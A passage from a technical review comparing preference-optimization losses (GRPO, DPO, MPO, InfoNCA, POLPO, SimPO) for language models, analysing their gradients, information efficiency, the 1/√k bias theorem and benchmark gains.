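The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good response has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, its gradient is zero until the next round. The same happens to a bad response once its ρ falls to 1 − ε. The original version of GRPO clips each token separately. A KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, keeps the model close to a reference model.

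The four example responses have a mean score of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.69:

| Response | Score | Score − mean | Advantage | Starting gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3.5 | +1.30 | −0.33 |
| B | 7 | +1.5 | +0.56 | −0.14 |
| C | 4 | −1.5 | −0.56 | +0.14 |
| D | 2 | −3.5 | −1.30 | +0.33 |

The last column is the gradient of the loss on each response's log-probability, leaving out response length and the KL penalty. Its values are close to the starting gradients of W-MPO with absolute weights, which are −0.37, −0.13, +0.13 and +0.37.

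Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so 5.9, 5.7, 5.4 and 5.2 would give the same advantages. With two responses, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the scores are 9 and 2 or 9 and 8.9. In larger groups, GRPO responds smoothly to small scoring errors. Raising B's score from 6 to 8 raises its advantage from 0.29 to 0.79. B's advantage reaches zero at a score of 5, where MPO abruptly moves B into the rejected set.

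### Where the three methods differ

| Method | Use of the group's mean score | Fresh samples | Use of score sizes | What limits drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA | none directly | optional | yes | finite targets for the gaps between implicit rewards |
| MPO | splits the responses into two sets | optional | only to find the mean | the reference model inside the implicit reward, and short training |
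| GRPO | subtracts it from every score | part of the standard method | relative to the group's spread | clipping and a KL penalty |

When α is large, InfoNCA behaves as if it had a baseline, although it has no explicit one. Its target for a response is then about 1/K + (score − mean)/(Kα), so its starting gradients are proportional to GRPO's.

Without clipping or division by the standard deviation, GRPO also shares an objective with InfoNCA. It directly increases the average reward minus a KL penalty, and InfoNCA's targets come from the exact solution to that problem. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, 2.69 in the example, has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient by 2.69, so a coefficient of 0.04 acts like an α of about 0.11. If the scores were a tenth as far apart, it would act like an α of about 0.011. GRPO therefore lets small score differences move the model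 much further than the objective without this division would.

The biggest difference appears later in training. Under DPO and MPO, the push on a response depends on the current implicit rewards and fades as the model gets the comparison right. GRPO's advantages depend only on the scores, and its push fades because the samples change. Once the model stops writing answers like D, its groups no longer contain any to push down. On a fixed dataset, D would have the same advantage of −1.30 in every pass.

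### Does GRPO need verifiable rewards?

Gupta and colleagues write in the MPO paper that GRPO works only with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passed test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which they cite, contradicts this. DeepSeek trained with GRPO on both rule-based scores, used for math and coding answers where possible, and scores from a learned reward model, used for prompts with no definite right answer, such as creative writing. The original DeepSeekMath experiments also used a learned reward model, although its training labels came from checking the answers. Gupta and colleagues' own GRPO baseline uses GPT-4's scores, which are not verifiable either.

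Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that GRPO's signed advantages are ideal when rules verify the rewards. This is more reasonable, since errors in the scores carry directly into the advantages. Repeatedly sampling new responses can also produce text that the reward model overrates, and DeepSeek prefers rules partly because they are hard to exploit in this way. The same risk applies to the version of MPO that samples and scores new responses over three rounds.

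### The offline GRPO baseline

Gupta and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on UltraFeedback, keeping the four responses and their scores fixed:

| Training | Mistral-7B, length-controlled win rate (%) | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard (%) | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled win rate (%) | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Offline GRPO | 10.1 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
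| DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |

Offline GRPO barely improves the win rate over the SFT model. This is weak evidence about GRPO as normally used, because training on fixed data removes the sampling from the current model that makes the updates weaken over time. The ratio ρ also loses its meaning, because its denominator should be the probability under the model that wrote the response, and other models wrote UltraFeedback's responses. If the baseline used the starting model's probability instead and kept the clipping, most of the gradient would vanish after small changes in probability, which might explain why the results stayed so close to SFT. The description of the baseline omits the denominator and the clipping range.

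DeepSeekMath includes a cleaner test of whether fresh samples help. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the model as it trained. The two versions performed about equally well at first, but the one trained on fresh samples did clearly better later.

GRPO-style training can still work on older data if the method is adapted to it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) recommends regularizing the updates and actively shaping the data distribution. A fairer offline baseline would include both.

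### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

When responses are simply right or wrong, GRPO takes a form much like MPO's. If a share p of the group is correct, the mean score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Leaving out clipping, the objective for the group becomes

√(p(1 − p)) · (average ρ of correct responses − average ρ of incorrect ones)

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) use this form in *It Takes Two* to argue that GRPO is "secretly DPO". *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes this form as a sum over all correct–incorrect pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the gradients of DPO and unclipped GRPO are built from the same pairwise differences and differ only in the positive weight they give each one.

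If A and B are correct and C and D are not, GRPO's starting gradients are −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 and +0.25, the same as MPO's. If only A is correct, they are −0.43 for A and +0.14 for each of the others, which is the same direction as the gradient of the one-versus-k loss. So when all the implicit rewards are equal and the labels are binary, the MPO and GRPO gradients for each prompt point in the same direction.

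GRPO and MPO weight prompts differently. With four responses, GRPO's total push in each direction is 0.43 whether one or three are correct, while MPO's is 0.75 when one is correct and 0.25 when three are. GRPO gives the most weight to prompts that the model gets right half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* compares how two variants weight prompts. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes the push to p(1 − p), and DAPO discards groups that are all correct or all incorrect.

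Calling GRPO "secretly DPO" is still an overstatement. Wu and colleagues count a loss as contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others, with almost any coefficients. Nearly every loss that compares preferred and rejected responses meets that definition, and those losses can train quite different models. GRPO also lacks DPO's automatic weighting. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) treats this as a weakness, because GRPO gives the same weight to a wrong answer that the model is very likely to produce and to one that it now almost never produces.

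### GRPO with two samples

If the contrast between correct and incorrect answers is what matters, a group of two should be enough. Wu and colleagues argue that the gradients of correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt are correlated, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the noise. With the best weight on the subtracted gradient, a correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance by 64%. This is their reply to the usual objection that the mean of two scores is a very poor baseline.

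They trained models on two sets of math problems, using either 2 or 16 samples per prompt. The table shows accuracy averaged over five math benchmarks, with 32 answers per problem. DS is their label for one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models.

| Model and training set | Before (%) | 2 samples (%) | 16 samples (%) | Hours, 2 samples | Hours, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
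| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DS 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Sixteen samples scored higher than two in four of the five comparisons, but by at most 2 points. Wu and colleagues report that two samples retain 98.1% of the performance of sixteen, with an eighth of the responses and about a fifth of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could do before training. Counting only the improvement over the starting model, two samples still retain about 94%.

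Pairs work least well on hard questions. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, a pair of responses includes both a right and a wrong answer only 18% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 16. Wu and colleagues argue that eight pairs spread over training are about as likely to include a correct answer as one group of 16. That is true when the total number of responses is the same, but their main experiments gave the two-sample version only an eighth as many. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates why any fixed group size is a compromise. With eight samples per question, the model learns nothing from a question it would first solve on the tenth attempt, and it uses more samples than it needs on a question it solves on the second.

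These results also apply only to right-or-wrong rewards. With scores from a judge, a pair always has advantages of +1 and −1 unless the scores are tied, so two-sample GRPO would give a near-tie the same weight as a large difference.

### POLPO: a preference loss on fresh samples

Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), by Yamashita and colleagues, combines the two families. The model generates eight new responses per prompt, as in GRPO, but trains on the exact ranking likelihood with DPO's implicit rewards.

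Suppose three programs face three tests. The first passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first is clearly better than the third, but neither can be ranked against the second. Three full rankings fit this, and their Plackett–Luce probabilities add up to

exp(r_θ(y_1)) / (exp(r_θ(y_1)) + exp(r_θ(y_3)))

This is the DPO probability for the first and third programs, with no term for the second. GRPO with the share of passed tests as the reward would give the programs advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. It would lower the second program's probability, even though that program is the only one that passes test 3.

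The table shows how often each method's responses passed every check. MBPP and APPS are coding benchmarks, and the other two test whether a response follows several instructions at once.

| Method | MBPP, 0.6B (%) | MBPP, 4B (%) | APPS (%) | IFM5 (%) | MulDimIF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for passing all checks | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 | 88.3 |
| GRPO, reward for share passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
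| DPO, all clear comparisons | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 |

This compares DPO and GRPO much more fairly than the offline baseline does, because all the methods train on fresh samples. GRPO scores higher on coding, DPO scores about 4 points higher on IFM5, and the two are close on MulDimIF. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that DPO gives up the exploration that makes GRPO effective. These results suggest that the lack of exploration comes from the fixed dataset, since the DPO loss can also use fresh samples.

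POLPO leads in every column, but its lead over DPO on IFM5 is only 0.3 points, and the APPS results come from a single training run. When both methods used only all-or-nothing labels, POLPO did no better than GRPO on MBPP. This fits the finding that the two losses are closely related when rewards are binary.

Another variant tests the effect of the missing automatic weighting. It uses POLPO's gradients at equal implicit rewards as fixed advantages in GRPO, so the weights no longer adapt to the model. MBPP accuracy was 40.5% for the smaller model and 66.2% for the larger, both below POLPO. Adapting the weights to the current implicit rewards therefore seems to help, although this variant also changes other parts of the update.

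The advantage of partial comparisons is clearest in a small artificial task, where a simple policy assembles a program and 60 tests check it. POLPO reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in all 15 runs, after roughly 100,000 samples. GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward never reached 90% in 512,000 samples, and GRPO with the share of passed tests as its reward reached it in 7 of 15 runs.

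### A common derivation from the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method samples candidates, keeps the best and refits the sampling distribution to them. In *Follow the Winners*, de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) derive both DPO and GRPO from a related framework. They start from a batch of N responses and a model of which outcome a judge would observe, then look for a policy that makes good outcomes likely without moving far from the current one.

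If the outcome is a Plackett–Luce ranking and N = 2, the result is DPO. If the outcome is a single winner, with chances proportional to exp(score), each response gets a coefficient of

score − log Σ exp(scores)

For the four example scores, the coefficients are −0.13, −2.13, −5.13 and −7.13. Replacing the logarithm with the mean score gives +3.5, +1.5, −1.5 and −3.5, which are GRPO's advantages before division by the standard deviation. The mean is never larger than the logarithm, so this replacement gives an upper bound on each coefficient. Raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee an improvement in the original objective, as de Vries and colleagues acknowledge, so the link to GRPO is looser than the link to DPO.

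The framework is useful for predicting how the two methods handle noisy scores. GRPO favors responses with higher average scores, while DPO favors responses that beat others more often. In a simple test with a good option and a worse but very noisy one, GRPO kept choosing the good option if the researchers lowered its learning rate as the noise grew, whereas the noise misled DPO. When rewards had rare extreme values, GRPO became unstable and DPO did not. Using the size of the scores therefore helps when the average is meaningful, but hurts when a few outliers dominate it.

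The paper's algorithm keeps past responses in a buffer, draws small batches from it and imitates the highest-scoring ones. On a question-answering task with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 35.5% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO in an earlier paper. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the algorithm performed about as well as GRPO when it kept the best one or two of five responses, but collapsed when it kept three. Many batches had fewer than three successes, so keeping three meant the model also imitated failures.

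### Current use

GRPO and pairwise training both remain in use in 2026. *SPS* (2026) describes GRPO as one of the most widely adopted reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, and discusses it for tasks where each answer is right or wrong. The 2026 recipes for LLM-jp-4 and CantoneseLLM v2 use pairwise training for responses that a judge has to score. Two reports are too few to establish how common this is, and the division isn't strict, since the DeepSeek-V3 recipe used GRPO for writing and role-play as well as for math and code.

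## Whether more responses per prompt help in theory

Gupta and colleagues support MPO with a theorem that "alignment bias" falls as 1/√k, where k is the number of preferred responses per prompt. If this held for MPO, going from one preferred response to four would halve the upper limit on the bias.

### The 1/√k theorem

An attribute is any number that describes a response, such as its length. Let μ_A be the attribute's average over all acceptable responses and μ_θ its average over the trained model's responses, both averaged over prompts. The model's bias on that attribute is |μ_θ − μ_A|.

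Gupta and colleagues assume that the attribute's standard deviation among acceptable responses is at most σ for every prompt. They also assume that the preferred responses are independent draws from the acceptable ones, and that the model can represent the true distribution given enough data. The theorem is then

expected bias ≤ σ/√k

The proof has three steps:

1. For each prompt, take the attribute's average over the k preferred responses. Its variance is at most σ²/k, so on average it misses the true mean by at most σ/√k.
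2. Average these errors over all prompts, which leaves the limit unchanged.
3. Set μ_θ equal to the average from step 1, averaged over prompts.

The result depends entirely on the third step, which the proof does not justify. Neither the MPO loss nor the rejected responses appear in the proof, even though it is presented in the appendix as proof that more accepted and rejected samples lower the bias. The same reasoning would apply to supervised fine-tuning on k good responses, and it would fit that case better, because a model that perfectly imitates k responses gives each one a probability of 1/k.

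MPO, by contrast, doesn't fix the model's average response length. Suppose A has 300 tokens and B has 250, so the sample average is 275. The MPO loss approaches zero once C and D have almost no weight relative to A and B. This can happen whether the model mostly writes A, B or something outside the group.

The independence assumption also fails in practice. In the on-policy experiments, the preferred responses are the two out of five that a reward model scores highest. If scores follow a normal distribution, those two are on average 0.83 standard deviations above the mean. A reward model that gives higher scores to long answers would therefore select unusually long ones. Keeping the top 40% of a larger pool would not help, because their average score would rise towards 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. One could define "acceptable" as the top 40%, but then the reward model's scores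 would determine which responses count as acceptable.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would give little reason to use more than one preferred response per prompt. The bias is an average over prompts, so errors on different prompts mostly cancel. With N prompts, k preferred responses per prompt and a standard deviation of σ, the limit is σ/√(Nk). For 60,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.41 tokens with one preferred response and 0.29 with two. The published limits are 100 and 71 tokens because the proof takes absolute values before averaging over prompts.

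The proof shows only that a sample mean becomes more accurate with more samples for each prompt separately. Neither InfoNCA's optimality theorem, which assumes unlimited data, nor AMPO's theorem about which responses to reject shows that more responses per prompt help.

An analysis has to separate three possible benefits. More responses per prompt may provide more information, a new loss may use the same information better, and extra responses may help more than extra prompts.

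### How much information a ranking adds

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine unknown quantities. Doubling it improves precision as much as doubling the data. Suppose four responses have equal true strengths and a judge's choices follow the Plackett–Luce model. Choosing the best of m responses then gives total information (the trace of the Fisher information matrix) of 1 − 1/m, so comparing a random pair gives 0.5 and picking the best of four gives 0.75.

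A full ranking gives more information. Wu and colleagues, who proposed the robust version of the Plackett–Luce loss, show that the curvature of that loss is a sum of one term per stage of the ranking. A ranking of four responses has three stages, and their information sums to 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.5, or about 1.92. By this measure, ranking four responses gives as much information as about 3.8 random pairs.

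More generally, if the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and the responses are independent samples, the information about the weights is proportional to that total.

Picking only the best response is much less useful, because 1 − 1/m stays below 1. Even the best of 100 gives less than twice the information of a pair. Research on learning from choices supports this. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves that a learner who sees only the winner learns at no faster a rate from larger sets than from pairs. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that seeing the top m in order can make learning up to m times as fast. These results are discouraging for the one-versus-k loss, which uses only the winner.

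Noise-contrastive estimation, the family of methods that InfoNCA comes from, has similar diminishing returns as random "noise" samples are added. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) analyzes the method's efficiency, which approaches that of ordinary maximum likelihood with enough noise samples. If the noise closely resembles the real data, k noise samples give k/(k + 1) of the maximum efficiency, which is 50% with one, 75% with three and 88% with seven. The comparison with preference training is loose, though, because noise samples are easy to generate and certain to be noise, while a judge has to decide which responses to reject.

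Experiments don't show anything like a fourfold gain. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the plain Plackett–Luce loss on fresh samples. Its agreement with the reward model's rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.223 with two responses per prompt and 0.218 with four. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, agreement rose from 0.121 to 0.152. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer lists require the reward model to make finer distinctions, which adds noise.

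### Why six pairs are not six observations

Six independent comparisons would have a total information of 3.0, which is more than a ranking of four responses contains, because the six pairs from one ranking overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so comparing A with C adds nothing. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, while a ranking of four responses has 24.

Comparisons that share no response, however, are independent under Plackett–Luce, such as A with B and C with D. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits rankings into such pairs to get independent data. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the same property to replace m separate comparisons with one ranking of 2m items. But the 2023 paper warns that this benefit might be an artifact of the model. A person ranking several copies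 of the same two items would be unlikely to judge each copy independently.

The overlap doesn't make training on all pairs wrong. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies two ways to learn a reward from rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model. One maximizes the likelihood of the full ranking. The other splits the ranking into all its pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. In the analysis, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features.

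The full likelihood and the split into pairs both converge to the right weights, with an error that shrinks like √(d/n) for n rankings. With enough data, the full likelihood is more accurate. Its proven error bound for finite data is worse because it grows with K², but Zhu, Jordan and Jiao think their analysis of that case is loose. In the simulations in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), the full likelihood also had a lower error than the split into pairs. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) treats splitting as a way to reduce computation at some loss of accuracy, which is useful for partial rankings whose exact likelihood takes too much computation.

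Training on all pairs loses little accuracy when lists are short. With four responses of equal strength, it extracts 1.80 of the 1.92 available units of information, so it wastes 6%. The waste is 12% with eight responses and approaches 25% for very long lists.

### How much of the ranking each loss uses

The same calculation works for the other losses. Near equal strengths, the correct signal for each response is its starting gradient under the Plackett–Luce loss, which is −0.75, −0.42, +0.08 and +1.08 for A, B, C and D. If another loss has starting gradients g and the Plackett–Luce gradients are s, the information it extracts is

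(Σ g_i · s_i)² / Σ g_i²

For best-against-worst DPO, this is (0.5 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 1.08)² / 0.5, or 1.68.

| Loss | Information extracted | Share of the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against random | 0.50 | 26% |
| One-versus-k | 0.75 | 39% |
| MPO, top two against bottom two | 1.36 | 71% |
| DPO, best against worst | 1.68 | 88% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 1.80 | 94% |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 1.92 | 100% |

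(The figure for best-against-random also accounts for the noise from the random draw.)

Best-against-worst DPO does surprisingly well. Its loss contains only two responses, but the judge picks them from all four, so the pair carries much more information than a random one. Using the full ranking perfectly would add only as much information as 14% more prompts. MPO extracts less information than best-against-worst DPO because it doesn't use the order within each set.

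This result doesn't depend much on the Plackett–Luce model. If the judge's noise is normally distributed instead, best-against-worst DPO extracts 92% of the information and MPO 77%. The result also holds when the judge gives the same ranking every time, as a reward model usually does. Counting the possible labels gives the same order, with 4 for the best response, 6 for an even split into two sets, 12 for the best and worst, and 24 for a full ranking.

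The calculation applies only when the responses are close in quality. It ignores the overall scale of the strengths, which best-against-worst DPO overstates by a factor of 1.8 and MPO by 2.3, though in practice β and the length of training largely determine that scale. The calculation also leaves out the sizes of the scores, which InfoNCA and W-MPO can use and which, if reliable, provide information that no ranking contains.

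Pairwise DPO can get most of the information advantage of scoring four responses if it trains on the best and worst of them. A group loss could still train a better model for other reasons, such as limiting the fall in the preferred response's probability.

### More responses or more prompts?

Suppose a developer can collect eight responses in total. Comparing a random pair on each of four prompts gives 2.0 units of information, ranking four responses on each of two prompts gives 3.8, and ranking all eight on one prompt gives 5.3. Larger groups give much more information, but this assumes that the model would learn the same thing from every prompt.

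If what makes a good answer varies from prompt to prompt, extra responses to one prompt say little about the others. A simple model gives each prompt its own feature weight, which varies around a common average with variance τ². With R responses in groups of K, the squared error in the estimated average is roughly

(K/R) · (τ² + 1/information per prompt)

The first term favors many small groups, while the second favors large ones because K divided by the information per prompt falls from 4.0 for pairs to 2.1 for groups of four and 1.5 for groups of eight. When the features have a variance of 1, groups of four beat random pairs if τ² is below about 1, but groups of eight beat groups of four only if τ² is below about 0.14. Moderate groups are therefore a reasonable default, and very large ones make sense only when prompts have a lot in common.

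In theory, whether a fixed budget is better spent on more responses per prompt or on more prompts depends on how much the prompts differ. Gupta and colleagues conclude from their experiment with reduced training data that several responses per prompt matter more than several prompts, but theory doesn't support that as a general rule.

A more accurate reward also doesn't guarantee a better model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct an example with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however much data there is. Some of the responses rarely appear in the data, so their estimated rewards can be much too high. Lowering the estimates for rarely seen responses fixes this, and the researchers think the penalty for drifting from the reference model serves a similar purpose. Extra responses help with this problem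 only if they cover kinds of answers the data would otherwise miss.

### When judges disagree

All of these results assume that one set of strengths describes the judges. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies what DPO learns when different people have different rewards. In one of its examples, half the users belong to each of two groups:

| Response | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Average reward |
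|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| G | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

DPO ranks responses by their normalized Borda count, which is the average chance of beating a response drawn from those in the comparison. If the data contain only F and G, G ranks slightly higher, consistent with its higher average reward. Adding H, which is nobody's favorite, puts F ahead of G, 0.62 to 0.55, because both groups prefer F to H but group 1 prefers H to G.

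Adding a response can therefore change what DPO learns about the others, and more data of the same kind would only make the model more certain that F is best. This fits the finding by Pukdee and colleagues that training finds the best approximation for the pairs actually compared, since a third response changes which pairs are compared. They also find that learning is more efficient when the comparisons connect the responses well. This is a reason to use more responses, but doing so doesn't remove the error from a wrong model.

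The losses also no longer all rank the same response first. If each user picks the best of the three, G gets 50.2% of the choices and F gets 48.9%, so the one-versus-k loss would still put G first. The Plackett–Luce loss, trained on full rankings from the same users, would put F first, as DPO on all pairs does. The full likelihood and the split into pairs no longer estimate the same thing in general, so comparing their efficiency is little help in choosing between them.

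In another example from the same paper, 90% of users slightly prefer one response, giving it a reward of 1 and the alternative 0.5. The other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. Its average reward is −0.1, against 0.5 for the alternative, but DPO still prefers it. Having the same users compare more responses wouldn't help, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Averaged numerical scores would help if people used the same scale, and InfoNCA could then favor the inoffensive response.

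Another way to handle disagreement is to show each user several responses and let them choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) prove that a model that offers k responses in this way can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any model that offers one, and that no method can guarantee more in general. Here k is the number of responses shown to a user, not the number used in training. The responses must also differ for this to help, and Cai and Zheng show that some preference-training methods can lead a model to give only a single answer that the majority prefers.

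## How large the measured gains over DPO are

Gupta and colleagues compared MPO with DPO in four settings. In two, SFT versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B trained on the responses in UltraFeedback. In the other two, instruction-tuned versions of the same models trained on responses they had generated. Across the four settings, MPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.4 to 8.7 points higher than DPO's, and W-MPO's was 2.7 to 11.8 points higher.

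The smallest and largest of these leads are both in the on-policy settings, where the DPO scores come from another paper that used a different reward model to rate the training responses.

### Training on UltraFeedback's responses

In the off-policy settings, Gupta and colleagues ran DPO and the group losses themselves. The group losses used all four responses to each prompt.

| Loss | Mistral, length-controlled (%) | Mistral, raw (%) | Mistral, Arena-Hard (%) | Llama, length-controlled (%) | Llama, raw (%) | Llama, Arena-Hard (%) |
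|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 14.9 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| One-versus-k | 15.2 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 13.5 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.1 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 14.9 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

MPO leads DPO by 1.8 and 1.5 points in length-controlled win rate. Meng and colleagues report standard errors of about 1 point for win rates in this range, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the errors are independent. MPO's leads could be noise. W-MPO's leads of 3.7 and 3.2 points are more convincing because they are a little more than twice that standard error.

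The gains are smaller on the other measures. In raw win rate, W-MPO leads DPO by only 1.1 points on Mistral and 1.5 on Llama. Much of its length-controlled lead therefore comes from the length adjustment, probably because its answers were shorter. On Arena-Hard, neither version of MPO beats DPO by more than half a point.

The rest of the table suggests that more responses don't help by themselves. All-pairs DPO and InfoNCA saw the same four responses as MPO and did worse than DPO trained on one pair. The one-versus-k loss also did worse than DPO on every measure except the length-controlled win rate on Llama, where it was 0.4 points ahead. Chen and colleagues found InfoNCA ahead of DPO, so the ranking of these losses varies between papers.

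Tuning may explain part of the measured gain. Gupta and colleagues used one learning rate per model for all the baselines, 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama, but list 4 × 10⁻⁷ for MPO on Mistral. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate varies between losses and greatly affects the results, so they tuned it separately for each loss. Gupta and colleagues also describe two ways of choosing a pair for the DPO baseline but don't state which one they used for the reported run.

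As further evidence, Gupta and colleagues report that the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses is wider under MPO than under the other losses. This is weak evidence of better answers, because when Meng and colleagues raised the margin in SimPO, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose at first and then fell.

### A second DPO run

Meng and colleagues had already trained DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from SFT models built with nearly the same recipe. Their DPO models had length-controlled win rates of 15.1% on Mistral and 18.2% on Llama. *REFA*, by the same team as MPO, uses these DPO figures instead of the team's own.

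| Lead in length-controlled win rate | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| MPO over Gupta and colleagues' DPO | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| MPO over Meng and colleagues' DPO | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| W-MPO over Gupta and colleagues' DPO | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| W-MPO over Meng and colleagues' DPO | 5.2 | 1.9 |

MPO's lead nearly disappears on Llama and almost doubles on Mistral, so the average across the two models hardly changes, at about 1.7 points for MPO and 3.5 for W-MPO. But the two DPO runs differ by 1.5 points on Mistral and 1.3 on Llama, about as much as MPO differs from DPO. Retraining all of these models might well change their order.

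Some changes to the pairwise loss bring larger gains than moving from pairs to sets. SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probability over tokens, reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on Mistral and 22.0% on Llama. It beat W-MPO on both models in length-controlled win rate, raw win rate and Arena-Hard score. Gupta and colleagues' off-policy table takes results for seven other methods from the SimPO paper but omits SimPO itself. They compare SimPO only with a reference-free version of MPO, in a separate chart. *REFA* includes SimPO and reports higher scores for it than for W-MPO.

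An even smaller change worked nearly as well on Mistral. Meng and colleagues kept DPO's reference model and used only one pair per prompt, but divided each implicit reward by the response's length, which raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%. They attribute the gain to a strong length bias in UltraFeedback's pairs. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, whose preferred and rejected responses were similar in length, the same change lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%.

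REFA uses sets of responses and averages over tokens. Off-policy, its unweighted set loss scored 22.8% on Mistral and 25.6% on Llama, 1.3 and 3.6 points above SimPO. The weighted version scored 24.6% and 26.6%. This comparison is fairer than the on-policy ones because both methods use data labeled with GPT-4's scores. But REFA also adds a penalty on the end-of-sequence token, and the SimPO figures again come from Meng and colleagues. They followed Zephyr's pipeline, so they presumably paired the best response with a random one. Pairing it with the worst response might have made a stronger baseline.

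### On-policy results and the reward model

For the on-policy settings, Gupta and colleagues had each instruction-tuned model write five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored the responses, and MPO training contrasted the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest-scoring ones.

The DPO results were taken from Meng and colleagues, who also sampled five responses per prompt but scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model. Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama experiments with labels from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

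| Loss | Scored by | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | PairRM | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 8.0 |
| SimPO | PairRM | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| DPO | ArmoRM | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 8.2 |
| SimPO | ArmoRM | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 8.0 |
| MPO | Skywork | 49.0 | 50.6 | 46.2 | 8.2 |
| W-MPO | Skywork | 52.1 | 52.5 | not reported | not reported |
| REFA, set loss | Skywork | 49.7 | 50.7 | 44.7 | 8.1 |

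In the MPO paper, MPO's length-controlled win rate is 8.7 points higher than DPO's, but training DPO on better labels, from ArmoRM, closes 7.9 points of that gap. Compared with DPO trained on ArmoRM labels, MPO leads by 0.8 points and W-MPO by 3.9. SimPO with ArmoRM labels has a higher length-controlled win rate than both, although its raw win rate is lower.

MPO's true advantage may differ from 0.8 points, because ArmoRM and Skywork are different models. If Skywork's labels are better, the lead could come from the labels, and if they are worse, MPO's advantage is larger than 0.8 points. Training DPO on the best and worst of the same Skywork-scored responses would settle the question with little extra work, since the responses and scores already exist.

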